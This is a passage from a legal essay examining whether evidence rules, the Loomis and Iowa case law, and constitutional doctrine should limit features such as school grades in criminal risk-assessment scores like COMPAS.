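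The choice of comparison group sometimes makes no practical difference. In the California case that Kaye discusses, the appeals court thought DNA statistics for a racial group were irrelevant without separate evidence that the attacker belonged to it. The likelihood ratios were 1.9 trillion using figures for white people, 2.6 trillion for Hispanic people and 9.1 trillion for Black people. These groups made up about 94 percent of the county's population. Kaye argued that all three figures were relevant because they showed that a chance match was improbable whoever the attacker was, and the state's supreme court reached the same conclusion in another case. The choice matters much more for grades, because their ratio of 1.25 is so close to 1 that a different comparison group can easily bring it down to 1.

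There is too little data for one proposed solution, which is to use the narrowest class available, defined by every feature that bears on the outcome. The COMPAS violence score uses 26 questions besides the two ages. Even if each had only two possible answers, they would divide people into 67 million groups, most of them empty.

Cheng (2009), in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, suggests choosing reference classes the way statisticians choose between models, by rewarding fit to the data and penalizing complexity. The penalty is needed because a model with too many details starts to fit chance patterns in the sample. In Shonubi's case, this method excludes the class of toll collectors because it gives worse predictions. In the invented example, it would also exclude grades, which make the model more complicated but no more accurate once it includes prior arrests. Cheng's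 method would therefore exclude more features than a literal reading of Rule 401, but it doesn't consider whether a question is fair to ask.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Christian Dahlman wants people who use a reference class to ask whether it is uniform and robust, and also whether it puts its members at an unfair disadvantage. Sullivan (2019), in *A Likelihood Story*, raises a similar difficulty with an example close to a risk score. He supposes that people of a certain gender, education level and criminal history are more violent than average, and asks whether that is evidence that one of them was violent on a particular occasion. He says it doesn't feel like a proper basis for deciding a case, and asks why not. The reason can't be that the likelihood ratio is 1, because in his example the group really is more violent.

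## Do the rules of evidence apply to risk scores in court?

Rule 401 would exclude few features from a risk score, and it does not bind judges in the hearings where they see most scores. Rule 1101(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts sentencing, bail hearings and decisions on probation from all the rules except those on privilege, which protect confidential communications such as those between clients and their lawyers. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 3142(f), repeats the exemption for hearings on whether to detain a defendant before trial. Many state courts also relax or ignore their evidence rules at these stages.

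The exemption also means that judges at sentencing don't have to apply Rule 702, a stricter rule that would be a bigger obstacle for risk scores than relevance. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to consider whether anyone has tested a method, how often it errs, whether other researchers have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it. A tool whose maker keeps the weights secret might struggle to meet these standards at trial.

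### What courts have required instead

The best-known case is Eric Loomis's. Wisconsin prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report, which corrections staff prepare for the judge, included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. He imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

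Loomis appealed on the ground of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He argued that he could not check a secret formula, that the scores described groups instead of him, and that COMPAS took his sex into account. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), all seven justices upheld the sentence. Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test. In a footnote, the court declined to decide that point because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

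The justices barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges may consider it when deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community, but it must not be the deciding factor, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The justices also required presentence reports to warn judges that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS in Wisconsin.

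These limits are hard to apply. When a defendant faces either probation or prison, deciding whether he can live safely in the community comes close to deciding whether to imprison him. The trial judge had mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, but the supreme court accepted his later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without them.

The justices did not examine individual features, though they noted a concern that tools may rate minority defendants as higher risk because of factors such as education. Relying on Northpointe's 2015 guide, they described the scores as based largely on criminal history. Loomis could check 21 answers about his record in his report, but he couldn't learn from them how his schooling had affected his scores, although Northpointe's earlier documents list education as a component of both recidivism scores. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained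 that the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe even though lawyers for both sides could answer few of the court's questions about how COMPAS worked.

Indiana had reached a similar position six years earlier. Anthony Malenchik, who had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property, scored 41 on the 54-item LSI-R, and the judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years, two of them suspended. The Indiana Supreme Court rejected his challenge under the state's version of Rule 702 in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010) because the rule did not apply at sentencing. The court explained that this exemption gives judges the widest range of relevant information. Defendants still have a due process right not to be sentenced on unreliable information, but the court considered the LSI-R reliable enough.

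The Indiana court held that a score is neither an aggravating circumstance (a reason for a harsher sentence) nor a mitigating one (a reason for a lighter sentence). Judges may use it to decide how a person serves a sentence, including whether to suspend part of it. In a companion case, *J.S. v. State*, summarized in Case Clips (2010), the court applied the same rule and found that a judge had not erred by disregarding a defendant's LSI-R score.

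Malenchik also objected to the LSI-R's content, arguing that family disharmony, economic status and social circumstances should carry no weight at sentencing. The court replied that Indiana law already requires every presentence report to cover family, economic status, employment and education. By that reasoning, an Indiana defendant could hardly claim that the law forbids considering school grades.

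Iowa's courts have put most of the burden of challenging risk scores on defendants. According to the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court avoided the constitutional question in three cases that December because the defendants had not raised it properly at sentencing. In one of them, *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), the judge had received only a one-sentence recommendation from the risk tool, for supervision "at an intensive level".

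The following year, in *State v. Headley* (2019), the Iowa Supreme Court held that risk scores are "pertinent information" that a sentencing judge may consider. The court used a dictionary definition of "pertinent" that requires only "some connection or relation" to the matter under discussion. That standard is about as low as Rule 401's "any tendency". The court did not ask whether the tools were valid, because the record contained no evidence about them.

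Demetrias Martin objected to the use of a risk assessment at his sentencing. He was serving 25 years for robbery, and a 2019 law required the judge to consider "a validated risk assessment", among other factors, when setting the minimum share of that term he had to serve. The minimum could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent, a difference of up to five years. His lawyer protested that he had no idea what questions the tool used. The judge said she would give the result little weight and chose 70 percent. In *State of Iowa v. Martin* (2024), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the sentence because Martin had not presented evidence of "some actual unsoundness" in the tool. Under Rule 702, by contrast, the party offering expert evidence has to show that it is reliable. The court did not decide what makes an assessment "validated".

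### Proposed Rule 707

According to Law360, proposed federal Rule 707 would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to explain it to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements before a court could admit it. The output of "basic scientific instruments" would be exempt. A COMPAS score attached to a report seems to be the kind of evidence the rule would cover.

The proposal is not in force as of December 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafted it, heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) reports that the Standing Committee, the body above the Advisory Committee, sent the rule back for revision and further study in June. In that article, Maya Williams writes that the Justice Department considered the rule unnecessary because Rule 702 already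 covered such evidence. In August, LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported plans for a small conference on the draft that fall.

Even if the rule takes effect, it will probably do little for defendants like Loomis. It would be one of the Federal Rules of Evidence, so Rule 1101(d) would still exempt sentencing and bail hearings from it unless the drafters changed that exemption too.

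### The case for applying the rules

In *Proving the Future in Criminal Cases* (2025), the law professor Christopher Slobogin argues that the rules on expert evidence should govern testimony about risk at sentencing, bail and commitment hearings. He thinks courts should not take away someone's liberty on the basis of bad evidence, even if judges can allow for weak evidence better than juries can, as defenders of the exemption usually argue. Nor does he think the lower standard of proof that usually applies in these hearings justifies it. *Daubert* itself was a lawsuit over money, and he argues that a person facing confinement should have at least as much protection.

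He would have judges ask whether testimony about risk is material, accurate enough to have probative value, and helpful to the decision maker, and whether the expert presents it without misleading anyone. The tests would apply to a psychologist's personal judgment as well as to a formula such as COMPAS. He assumes for the sake of argument that risk is a proper ground for punishment.

Whether a risk score is material depends first on the risk the statute specifies. Texas's death penalty statute requires a risk of "acts of violence", and laws on committing sexual predators require a risk of predatory sexual violence. A score for the risk of any rearrest measures neither. Even scores for violence can be too broad. COMPAS, for example, counts misdemeanor assaults as violent offenses.

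The period a score covers matters as well. Federal law normally requires a trial within about 100 days of arrest, but many tools predict conduct over two years or more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 450 of 1,000 people with a certain score are arrested again within two years, and that 90 of them are arrested for violence. If those 90 people's first violent arrests are spread evenly over the two years, about 10 will happen in the first twelve weeks. A judge deciding whether to detain someone with this score until a trial twelve weeks away might hear that the risk is 45 percent, when the risk of an arrest for violence before the trial is about 1 percent. Arrests may cluster in the early weeks, but even twice as many in those twelve weeks would raise the risk to only about 2 percent.

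Slobogin would call the two-year score immaterial in that hearing. This is stricter than Rule 401, which requires only a slight connection, and people with a high risk of any rearrest are probably also somewhat more likely than others to commit violence before trial. His argument is stronger under Rule 702, because a figure of 45 percent doesn't help a judge who needs to know about a risk of 1 percent, and could easily mislead that judge.

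The law may also require a court to consider whether something milder than confinement would prevent the harm. Many formulas can't help with this, because they rely mostly on facts that no program can change, such as age at first offense.

Testimony about a risk score can also be immaterial because the tool was tested on the wrong population. A tool tested on people with serious mental illness may be of little use in assessing a sex offender with a personality disorder, even if it was accurate for the original group. The error can be large. In New York, drunk drivers were rearrested far less often than other people with the same COMPAS score. Slobogin criticizes the *Loomis* court for recognizing this problem but letting judges use COMPAS before anyone had validated it in Wisconsin. He does not require the tested population to match the defendant perfectly, and he rejects the broader objection,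 which some judges have accepted, that statistics about other people are irrelevant to a defendant.

### Measuring accuracy, and who should do it

A low error rate is not enough to show probative value. In the groups Slobogin discusses, only 5 to 20 percent of people commit a new violent offense, so a tool that predicted violence from nobody would be right at least 80 percent of the time. It would also be useless for finding the dangerous few. He therefore wants evidence on several measures:

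- how well the tool ranks people, usually given as an AUC, which is between about 0.65 and 0.80 for most methods
- whether the predicted rates match the actual ones, as when a tool says that 20 percent of a group will be rearrested and about 20 percent are
- whether the tool is still accurate after changes in policing, crime rates or the local population
- whether different assessors give similar people similar scores
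- whether the assessor in the case at hand got the facts right and scored them properly

He leaves it to courts to decide how high an AUC must be.

Only the last of these measures depends on the individual defendant. Slobogin proposes that an independent body, preferably with help from a university, check the others once for the whole jurisdiction. If no such body exists, he would have the court appoint its own expert. Most defendants in these hearings are poor, and their lawyers can't afford experts. Cross-examination is also a clumsy way to expose the weaknesses of statistical studies. And when each side calls one expert, a judge may think the field is evenly split even if 99 researchers in 100 agree with one of them.

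The Iowa cases support him. Justice Brent Appel, who agreed with the result in *Guise* but wrote separately, noted that defendants usually get the presentence report only a few days before sentencing. A serious challenge to a tool could keep a jailed defendant, perhaps one hoping for probation, in jail for weeks longer. Even a lawyer who could pay for an expert might advise against it. A single statewide review would spare each defendant that choice, though it would need to be open to challenge in case the reviewers made a mistake.

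Accurate testimony must also tell judges something they couldn't work out alone. In the 2018 *Science Advances* article that started the dispute over "137 inputs", ordinary people predicted rearrest correctly about 62 percent of the time, against 65 percent for COMPAS. Slobogin replies that the participants saw only a few facts, all of them good predictors, and learned after each guess whether they were right. In a follow-up study by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues, people without that feedback did much worse than a statistical tool. When they also had to sort through more detailed information, they did barely better than chance. Judges, too, rarely learn whether their predictions were right, and they work from detailed files.

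Slobogin's last test is about presentation. An expert should say what percentage of people with the same characteristics commit a certain kind of offense within a certain time if nobody intervenes, rather than only saying that a defendant will reoffend or is "high risk". The judge who sentenced Loomis had only bars on a scale from 1 to 10. Slobogin would also reject the secrecy that the *Loomis* court allowed, because neither reviewers nor defense lawyers can check a tool properly without knowing its contents.

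### Applying the tests to a single feature

Slobogin's tests apply to a whole score or an expert's opinion. A score could pass all of them and still include a useless question, so some of the tests have to change before anyone can use them to decide whether a score should include school grades.

The AUC shows why. In the earlier invented example, 50 percent of the rearrested defendants had poor grades, against 40 percent of the others. If we pick one person at random from each group, only the rearrested person has poor grades in 30 percent of pairs (0.5 × 0.6). Only the other person does in 20 percent, and the remaining 50 percent are ties, which count as half. Grades alone therefore have an AUC of 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. If a court set the minimum AUC for whole scores at 0.65, grades would fall below it, but so would many useful features, since few facts predict much on their own.

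Prior arrests do better in the same example, where 75 percent of the rearrested people had many prior arrests, against 33 percent of the others. This gives an AUC of 0.71. Adding grades leaves the AUC at 0.71, because they are redundant in that example. A court that tested only the combined score would approve it with the grades included. The better test for a single feature is incremental validity, which is how much accuracy it adds to the rest of the score. This test also fits Slobogin's requirement of helpfulness, if the other features are treated as what the judge already knows.

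Materiality applies to a feature much as it does to a score, but the answer can differ from one feature to the next. Grades might help predict rearrest for any offense but not violence in the next twelve weeks. Northpointe used schooling to predict new offenses but not missed court dates. An adult's high-school grades are also fixed, so they can't show whether a treatment program is working, although a test of current reading skills might.

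Defendants have the best chance of challenging a feature on the facts of their case, but they can still lose. Ryan Allen, who had been convicted of robbery, was working as a prison barber for 58 cents an hour by the time he was resentenced, yet the risk tool listed him as "unsatisfactory, or unemployed, or unemployable". He said that correcting this would lower his predicted risk of committing another crime with a victim. In *State of Iowa v. Ryan Matthew Allen* (2025), the Iowa Court of Appeals upheld the sentence because he had not shown that the tool was meant to count prison jobs, and the trial judge had taken his work into account anyway.

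Allen's complaint was partly about the facts of his own case and partly about how the tool defined employment. Slobogin would have the trial judge check the facts and the reviewing body settle the definition for everyone. Allen had to argue both at his sentencing, before a judge who admitted, "I'm not sure why they check what they check."

Some features raise a legal problem that measuring a score's accuracy cannot reveal. Iowa judges may not base a sentence on dismissed charges or on arrests that did not lead to conviction. In *Guise*, Appel asked how such facts could "come in the back door" as part of a risk score. If they predict rearrest, including them would make the score more accurate, and it would do better on Slobogin's tests. Somebody therefore has to check each feature to enforce the ban. This argument wouldn't exclude school grades in Indiana, where judges must receive information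 on education, but it could exclude them wherever the law forbids judges to consider schooling directly.

### Tools built to assign treatment

In *Punishing Risk* (2018), the legal scholar Erin Collins objects that judges are using these tools for something they were not designed to do. Corrections departments adopted the tools to decide who needed supervision and services, and courts then began using them to decide punishment. Collins calls this an "off-label" use, the term for prescribing a drug for a condition it was not approved to treat.

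The tools' makers have said much the same. The developer of COMPAS said he did not design it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The Indiana court quoted the LSI-R manual's statement that the instrument "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

The change of purpose matters for a question about school. A probation officer who learns that someone did badly at school may offer them a place in a literacy class. At sentencing, the same answer may raise the person's risk score and help keep them in prison. The statistical link with rearrest is the same in both cases, but it may justify offering help without justifying punishment.

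In Allen's case, for example, the appeals court defended the tool's treatment of his job by saying that the tool was meant to assign a level of supervision in the community, where he had been unemployed. But the trial judge was using it to help decide how many years he must spend in prison before he could be released.

One reply to Collins is that a state can build a tool for sentencing, as Pennsylvania's legislature ordered. That would address the mismatch in design, but a poor school record could still lengthen a sentence. The other reply is that judges without a score will guess at risk anyway. Appel, despite his doubts, warned that sentencing by intuition may reveal "more about the judge than the person being sentenced". This is a good reason to give judges better information about risk, especially when it might keep a low-risk person out of prison, but it doesn't show that every fact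 that improves a prediction is a fair reason for a longer sentence.

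## When is relevant information still kept out?

The relevance rule excludes so little that judges rely mostly on other rules to keep evidence out. A guide from Pace University gives the example of a train station with a broken railing. Someone falls and sues, and a week later the company mends the railing. The repair is some evidence that the railing was dangerous, but Rule 407 bars the injured person from using it to prove negligence, because companies would otherwise have a reason to leave railings broken. Similar rules cover settlement offers, offers to pay medical bills, plea talks and liability insurance.

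The same reasoning could justify excluding some features from a risk score. If a score counted drug treatment against people, some would avoid treatment. Counting poor grades gives a defendant a reason to hide them from an interviewer who might have offered him a reading class, though it wouldn't discourage anyone from studying.

### Unfair prejudice without a jury

Rule 403 is the most general of these exclusions. It lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion, wasted time or needless repetition substantially outweigh its probative value. The word "substantially" makes the rule favor admission. Evidence isn't unfairly prejudicial just because it hurts somebody's case, since nearly all useful evidence does. The rule's drafters were worried about decisions made on an improper basis, commonly an emotional one.

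In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), prosecutors had charged a man with assault and with possessing a gun despite an earlier felony conviction. He offered to admit the conviction so that the jury wouldn't hear that it was for an assault causing serious injury. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have accepted the offer. The name of the crime added almost nothing to the proof that he was a felon, but it might have led jurors to convict him for being a violent man.

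A formula has no emotions, so the usual worry about an angry or frightened jury doesn't apply, but the past cases used to set its weights can also be a source of prejudice. Suppose the police patrol some districts heavily and make arrests there for conduct they would miss elsewhere, and schools in those districts give lower grades. Poor grades will then raise a person's score partly because they are associated with heavy policing. The formula may predict arrests well and still mislead a judge who wants to know how likely someone is to commit a crime.

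The people who read the score can also misuse it. *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (Starr, 2014) describes a small experiment with two fictional defendants whose crimes differed slightly. All the participants read the same facts, and half also saw the defendants' risk scores. Those who saw no scores gave the longer sentence to the more blameworthy man, while those who saw them gave it to the riskier one. Starr, a law professor, calls the result tentative because judges might behave differently. Slobogin's requirement that experts present scores without misleading anyone is aimed at this sort of danger. Removing grades from the score would not help, since readers would presumably react to it the same way.

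Sometimes the fact itself is the improper basis for the decision. Many people would object to giving someone a longer sentence for being poor, even if poverty predicted rearrest. But Rule 403 does not list improper bases, so anyone applying it to features would have to find one elsewhere, for example in the Constitution.

Rule 403 is more helpful on how to measure probative value. In *Old Chief*, the Supreme Court compared the disputed evidence with other ways of proving the same point. The equivalent for a feature is its incremental validity, or how much it improves prediction beyond the other features. If grades add nothing to prior arrests, as in the invented example, even a slight danger of prejudice would justify leaving them out. In New York, school and work problems did improve prediction beyond criminal involvement, so a critic would have to show a serious danger to exclude them under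 Rule 403.

### The ban on propensity reasoning

Rule 404 is a bigger problem for risk scores. At a burglary trial, the prosecutor may not argue that the defendant has burgled three houses before and so probably burgled this one. The prosecutor may use the earlier burglaries for another purpose, such as showing that the defendant knew how to disable a certain alarm. The ban applies even though the earlier burglaries are probably relevant, with a likelihood ratio well above 1. The usual reasons for it are that jurors may give a person's past too much weight or punish him for it again.

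A recidivism score is the same kind of inference, made with arithmetic. Applied literally, Rule 404 would remove at least seven of the PSA's nine features, because only age and the nature of the present charge don't concern the person's other acts. In a tool that used school records, a suspension for fighting would have to be removed. Grades might stay, since a low grade is hardly an act, although a lawyer could call it evidence of laziness. It would be absurd for a tool to keep grades and discard felony convictions, so the rule can't transfer in this form.

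Rule 404 bars the use of character to prove what someone did on a particular occasion, but Rule 405 allows evidence of character when character is itself the thing to be proved. If a man lends his car to a driver he knows to be reckless and an injured person sues him, the driver's earlier crashes are part of what the case is about. A sentencing judge is in a similar position if the law makes future danger a ground for the sentence. Federal law does this by requiring judges to consider the need "to protect the public from further crimes of the defendant".

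Some people object to that ground altogether. In 2014, Attorney General Eric Holder said that sentences should not depend on "the possibility of a future crime that has not taken place". Richard Kopf, a senior federal judge in Nebraska, replied in *Federal Supervised Release and Actuarial Data (including Age, Race, and Gender)* (2015) that Congress had already decided the question, and pointed to the instruction about further crimes. He is right about the law, though this doesn't answer a moral objection. But Holder's objection is a reason to oppose all recidivism scores at sentencing, whatever their features, so deciding between grades and prior arrests requires some other rule.

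### Facts collected for one purpose only

Judges often admit evidence for one purpose and tell the jury to ignore it for another. Rule 105 requires them to do so if a party asks. The repair of the railing, for example, can help prove that the company owned it. A risk tool could treat grades the same way. Staff would record them in order to offer classes, but the software would leave them out of the risk score.

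When Kopf described the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) in 2015, the tool, which federal probation officers use for people under supervision, had 15 items that counted toward the score and 41 that didn't. A person's highest level of education counted, but officers noted trouble with reading and writing only as a possible obstacle to treatment. The 41 items were unscored less out of concern for fairness than because the courts' researchers had not been able to test them on federal cases. The tool may have changed since, as a later issue of a journal published by U.S. Courts includes an article by Thomas Cohen and Kristin Bechtel on removing the unscored items.

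Telling people to use information for only one purpose often fails. Starr cites research that describes limiting instructions to juries as "notoriously ineffective", partly because they draw attention to the evidence that jurors are supposed to ignore. For similar reasons, she doubts that judges could use risk scores only to shorten sentences. A judge who has seen a high score can't easily forget it, and one who expects to reduce the sentence later may start with a longer one.

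A formula doesn't have this weakness, because if the designers leave grades out, a defendant's answer about them cannot change his score. The remaining danger is that a judge will read the needs results in a COMPAS report as predictions, so the limit would have to cover what judges see as well as what the software adds up. For instance, a court could withhold the needs results until the judge has decided on the length of any prison term. With that protection, Rule 105 is probably the best model for grades among the rules of evidence, since it keeps the benefit of asking about them.

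### Beliefs, friends and relatives

The Constitution excludes some facts even at sentencing, where the rules of evidence don't apply. In 1986, David Dawson escaped from prison, broke into a Delaware home and killed the person inside. Before deciding whether he should be executed, the jury heard that he belonged to the Aryan Brotherhood. The jurors were told only that the group was a white racist prison gang with separate branches in many prisons, and they recommended death.

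In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the prosecution violated the First Amendment by presenting evidence at sentencing that Dawson belonged to the Aryan Brotherhood, a white racist prison gang, because the evidence "proved nothing more than Dawson's abstract beliefs". Dawson and his victim were both white, and the prosecution had not shown that the gang had committed or endorsed any violence. Delaware's statute allowed "all relevant evidence" about a defendant's character and propensities, but the Court held that the state could not avoid the First Amendment by labeling his beliefs "character" evidence.

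In the same ruling, however, the justices said that membership in a group that endorses killing might be relevant to whether a defendant will be dangerous. In 1997, a federal appeals court allowed evidence of Aryan Brotherhood membership against a convicted murderer named Fuller, because the prosecution had also told the jury about the gang's violence.

Karp argues that questions about attitudes break the rule in *Dawson*. COMPAS has a section of eleven statements on criminal attitudes, such as "The law doesn't help average people." A 1999 questionnaire for another tool, the Offender Screening Tool, includes "I think it is okay to have tattoos or bodypiercing." Every defendant gets the same questions, so nobody has linked the answers to the particular crime. Karp thinks no correlation, however strong, can supply that link. If a study found that fans of the children's program *Teletubbies*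 were 90 percent more likely to commit crimes, a judge still could not hold being a fan against a defendant.

In her view, it also doesn't help that the answer is one item among many, because the First Amendment forbids giving it any weight. She proposes a test called "Would You Put it on the Record": if a judge couldn't give an item as a reason in open court, it shouldn't be in a tool used at sentencing. For example, a judge who announced that a sentence was based partly on the defendant's approval of tattoos would invite an appeal.

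The test is appealing, but Karp may read *Dawson* too broadly. The Supreme Court objected to evidence of beliefs that had "no bearing on the issue being tried", and at many sentencings one issue is whether the defendant will offend again. A state could argue that a proven correlation with reoffending bears on that issue. The criminologist J.C. Oleson, whom Karp quotes, expected most courts to reject free speech challenges to risk-based sentencing, though she points out that he simply assumed this. Fuller's case suggests a middle position, because the prosecution gave the jury a reason to think that membership made violence more likely, which a correlation alone does not do.

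The argument also matters less for COMPAS than for the LSI-R, because the attitude questions in COMPAS don't seem to affect either recidivism score, while attitudes count toward the LSI-R total. *Dawson* doesn't protect a defendant from questions about school grades, because grades don't express a belief.

Karp would ban questions about relatives' crimes at every stage of a criminal case, under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She calls such questions a form of kin punishment. She thinks the case against questions about friends is weaker. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the Constitution protects friendship at all.

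Karp's main authorities are two civil cases. In *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down a law that put children born outside marriage behind their siblings in line for a dead parent's workers' compensation. In *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), it struck down a law denying free public schooling to undocumented children. In both cases, the justices wrote that the law should not make children suffer for what their parents did. Karp concludes that a state needs a substantial reason to count a parent's arrest, and she finds none because she thinks family items don't improve predictions.

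Karp concedes that the decisions did not depend on the statements she quotes. The Supreme Court also said in 1988 that it had not extended *Plyler* beyond its "unique circumstances". The principle applies better to a father's arrest than to a wife's, because people choose whom they marry. Karp's moral case about parents is strong, but a court would have to extend existing law to accept it.

### Schooling, work and poverty

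Starr makes an equal protection argument that covers education and employment. Courts uphold most legal distinctions if they have some rational basis, but they demand much stronger reasons when a state treats people differently by sex or race. *Craig v. Boren* (1976) concerned a law that set the drinking age for certain drinks higher for men than for women. The state's figures showed that police arrested 2 percent of young men and 0.18 percent of young women for drunk driving.

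This is strong evidence by the standard of relevance. The rate for men is eleven times the rate for women, whereas in New York the rearrest rate in the top band of the school and work scale was less than twice that in the bottom band. The Supreme Court struck down the law anyway. Starr takes this and later cases to mean that a state can't defend such a distinction by showing that a generalization about a group is true, because people have a right to be treated as individuals.

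The government normally needs only a rational basis for treating people differently by wealth. Starr argues that criminal cases are different, relying mainly on *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983). Danny Bearden lost his job and fell behind on a fine and restitution, so a court revoked his probation and sent him to prison. Georgia argued that his poverty made him more likely to commit crimes, and cited studies that were mainly about unemployment. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Bearden, refusing to let the state justify prison by "lumping him together with other poor persons and thereby classifying him as dangerous".

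Starr thinks a tool does the same thing when it adds points for unemployment or lack of education, because she considers both proxies for poverty. She describes a Missouri tool on which an unemployed 20-year-old high-school dropout cannot rate better than average, even with no criminal record and a minor offense.

Defenders of the tools can point to another passage in *Bearden*, where the Court said a sentencing judge may consider a defendant's "employment history and financial resources". Starr replies that the passage is about finding a suitable punishment for people who can't pay a fine, and doesn't permit extra punishment. Starr's reading seems better, since the justices separately rejected the argument about future crime. But a court could limit the ruling to people like Bearden, who would have stayed out of prison if he had been able to pay.

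The school and work scale in New York still predicted rearrest after controlling for financial problems, so it seems to reflect more than a lack of money. This weakens Starr's claim that education is a proxy for poverty, although a scale of financial problems is only a rough measure of how poor someone is.

Oleson was more hopeful about equal protection than about free speech, and thought some courts would be sympathetic to such claims. His 2011 article lists 17 predictors of reoffending, drawn from an analysis of 131 studies. They include race, gender, family background and the economic status of the family a person was born into. Kopf uses the same list to argue the opposite, that judges should have all the predictors. He writes that some people are born poor and others less intelligent, and he sees no sense in making allowances for one kind of bad luck but not the other. He adds that such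 allowances would not comfort the victim of a new crime.

Kopf thought that even the use of race might survive strict scrutiny, because the Supreme Court had let a law school consider it among other factors in admissions. The Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, so that argument has lost its main support. His point about luck is more persuasive for schooling, which has no comparable legal protection. But it assumes that accuracy about risk matters more at sentencing than whether the state punishes people for disadvantages they didn't choose.

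In Eric Loomis's case, the Wisconsin justices did not decide whether COMPAS's use of sex violated equal protection, because Loomis had argued only that it violated due process. They did say that taking sex into account made COMPAS more accurate, which is close to the defense that failed in *Craig*.

### What Congress decided about education

Congress addressed education in its instructions to the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines. Section 994(d) of Title 28 of the U.S. Code lists eleven facts about defendants, including education, vocational skills and employment record. The Commission must consider whether each has "any relevance" to a sentence and use it only to that extent. The guidelines must also be "entirely neutral" as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status.

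Subsection (e) is stricter. When the guidelines recommend a prison term or its length, they must reflect "the general inappropriateness" of considering education, vocational skills, employment record, and family and community ties. In subsection (k), Congress added that it is inappropriate to send people to prison to give them education or job training they need.

Congress thus divided the uses of education by purpose, much as a judge does with evidence under Rule 105. A defendant's poor schooling might be a reason to require a class during probation, but it should not normally be a reason to imprison him or lengthen his prison term. If the Commission built a risk score into its recommendations on prison, subsection (e) would be a strong argument for leaving grades out, however well they predicted rearrest. The word "general" leaves room for exceptions.

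The instruction is addressed to the U.S. Sentencing Commission rather than to judges, who have not had to follow the guidelines since the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Another statute requires judges to consider "the history and characteristics of the defendant", which can include schooling. The Commission discussed both statutes together in earlier guideline commentary.

According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Appendix B Part III*, the Commission has since deleted its policy statements on specific personal characteristics, in an amendment that took effect on November 1, 2025. The amendment also deleted departures, which were approved reasons for a sentence outside the guideline range, because judges had been using them less. The Commission intended the amendment to be "outcome neutral". The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 836* also deleted the manual's introduction,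 which had explained many of the original policy choices. Section 994 is still law, since only Congress can repeal it. The Commission must still follow subsection (e) when it writes guidelines on prison, but a judge in an individual case now considers education under the general statute on history and characteristics.

Lawmakers exclude different information for different decisions. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, found that some policies contradict each other on whether risk tools may use certain demographic features. They also note that the federal bail statute requires judges to consider employment. A defendant's work record can therefore count toward his release before trial, though it should generally not affect the prison term that the guidelines recommend.

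## Is a statistical link enough to make a feature relevant?

A defendant may accept that poor school grades predict rearrest and still call the question about them irrelevant. He may mean that poor grades don't cause crime, or that nobody can explain why they should matter. He may object that figures about other people prove nothing about him, or that as a teenager he couldn't have known his grades would count against him in court. None of these objections makes grades irrelevant under Rule 401, which requires only that evidence change a probability. But the people who approve risk scores could adopt a stricter definition, and each objection has serious defenders in philosophy or law.

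### Features that help cause the outcome

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Thomson (1986) gives a prominent argument for wanting a causal link. Suppose a taxi weaving across the road one night forces Mrs. Smith to swerve into a parked car, and she breaks both legs. She could not see the taxi's color. The town has two taxi companies, Red Cab and Green Cab, and Red Cab ran six of the ten taxis out that night. The probability that Red Cab caused the accident is therefore 0.6, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet most people feel uneasy about making Red Cab pay. Ross notes in a later paper on such cases that psychologists have found the same reluctance in experiments and call it the Wells effect.

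Thomson thought the statistical evidence lacked a causal connection to the accident. A witness who says the taxi looked red would supply one, because the taxi's color would explain what he saw. Proof that Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening, and that it turned into a drunken brawl, would also supply one, because the party would explain the bad driving. A report that a red taxi hit a parked car four blocks farther on and that its driver seemed drunk would do the same, because his drunkenness would explain both crashes.

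She did not claim that such evidence is always stronger, since eyewitnesses can be less reliable than a count of taxis. Her concern was that a jury relying only on the number of red taxis would need luck to reach the right verdict. Similarly, if a man holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, his friend can be 95 percent sure that he will lose but doesn't know it, even if the prediction turns out to be right. A causal connection gives the jury something closer to a guarantee. She did not object to numbers as such. If the racial makeup of a company's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

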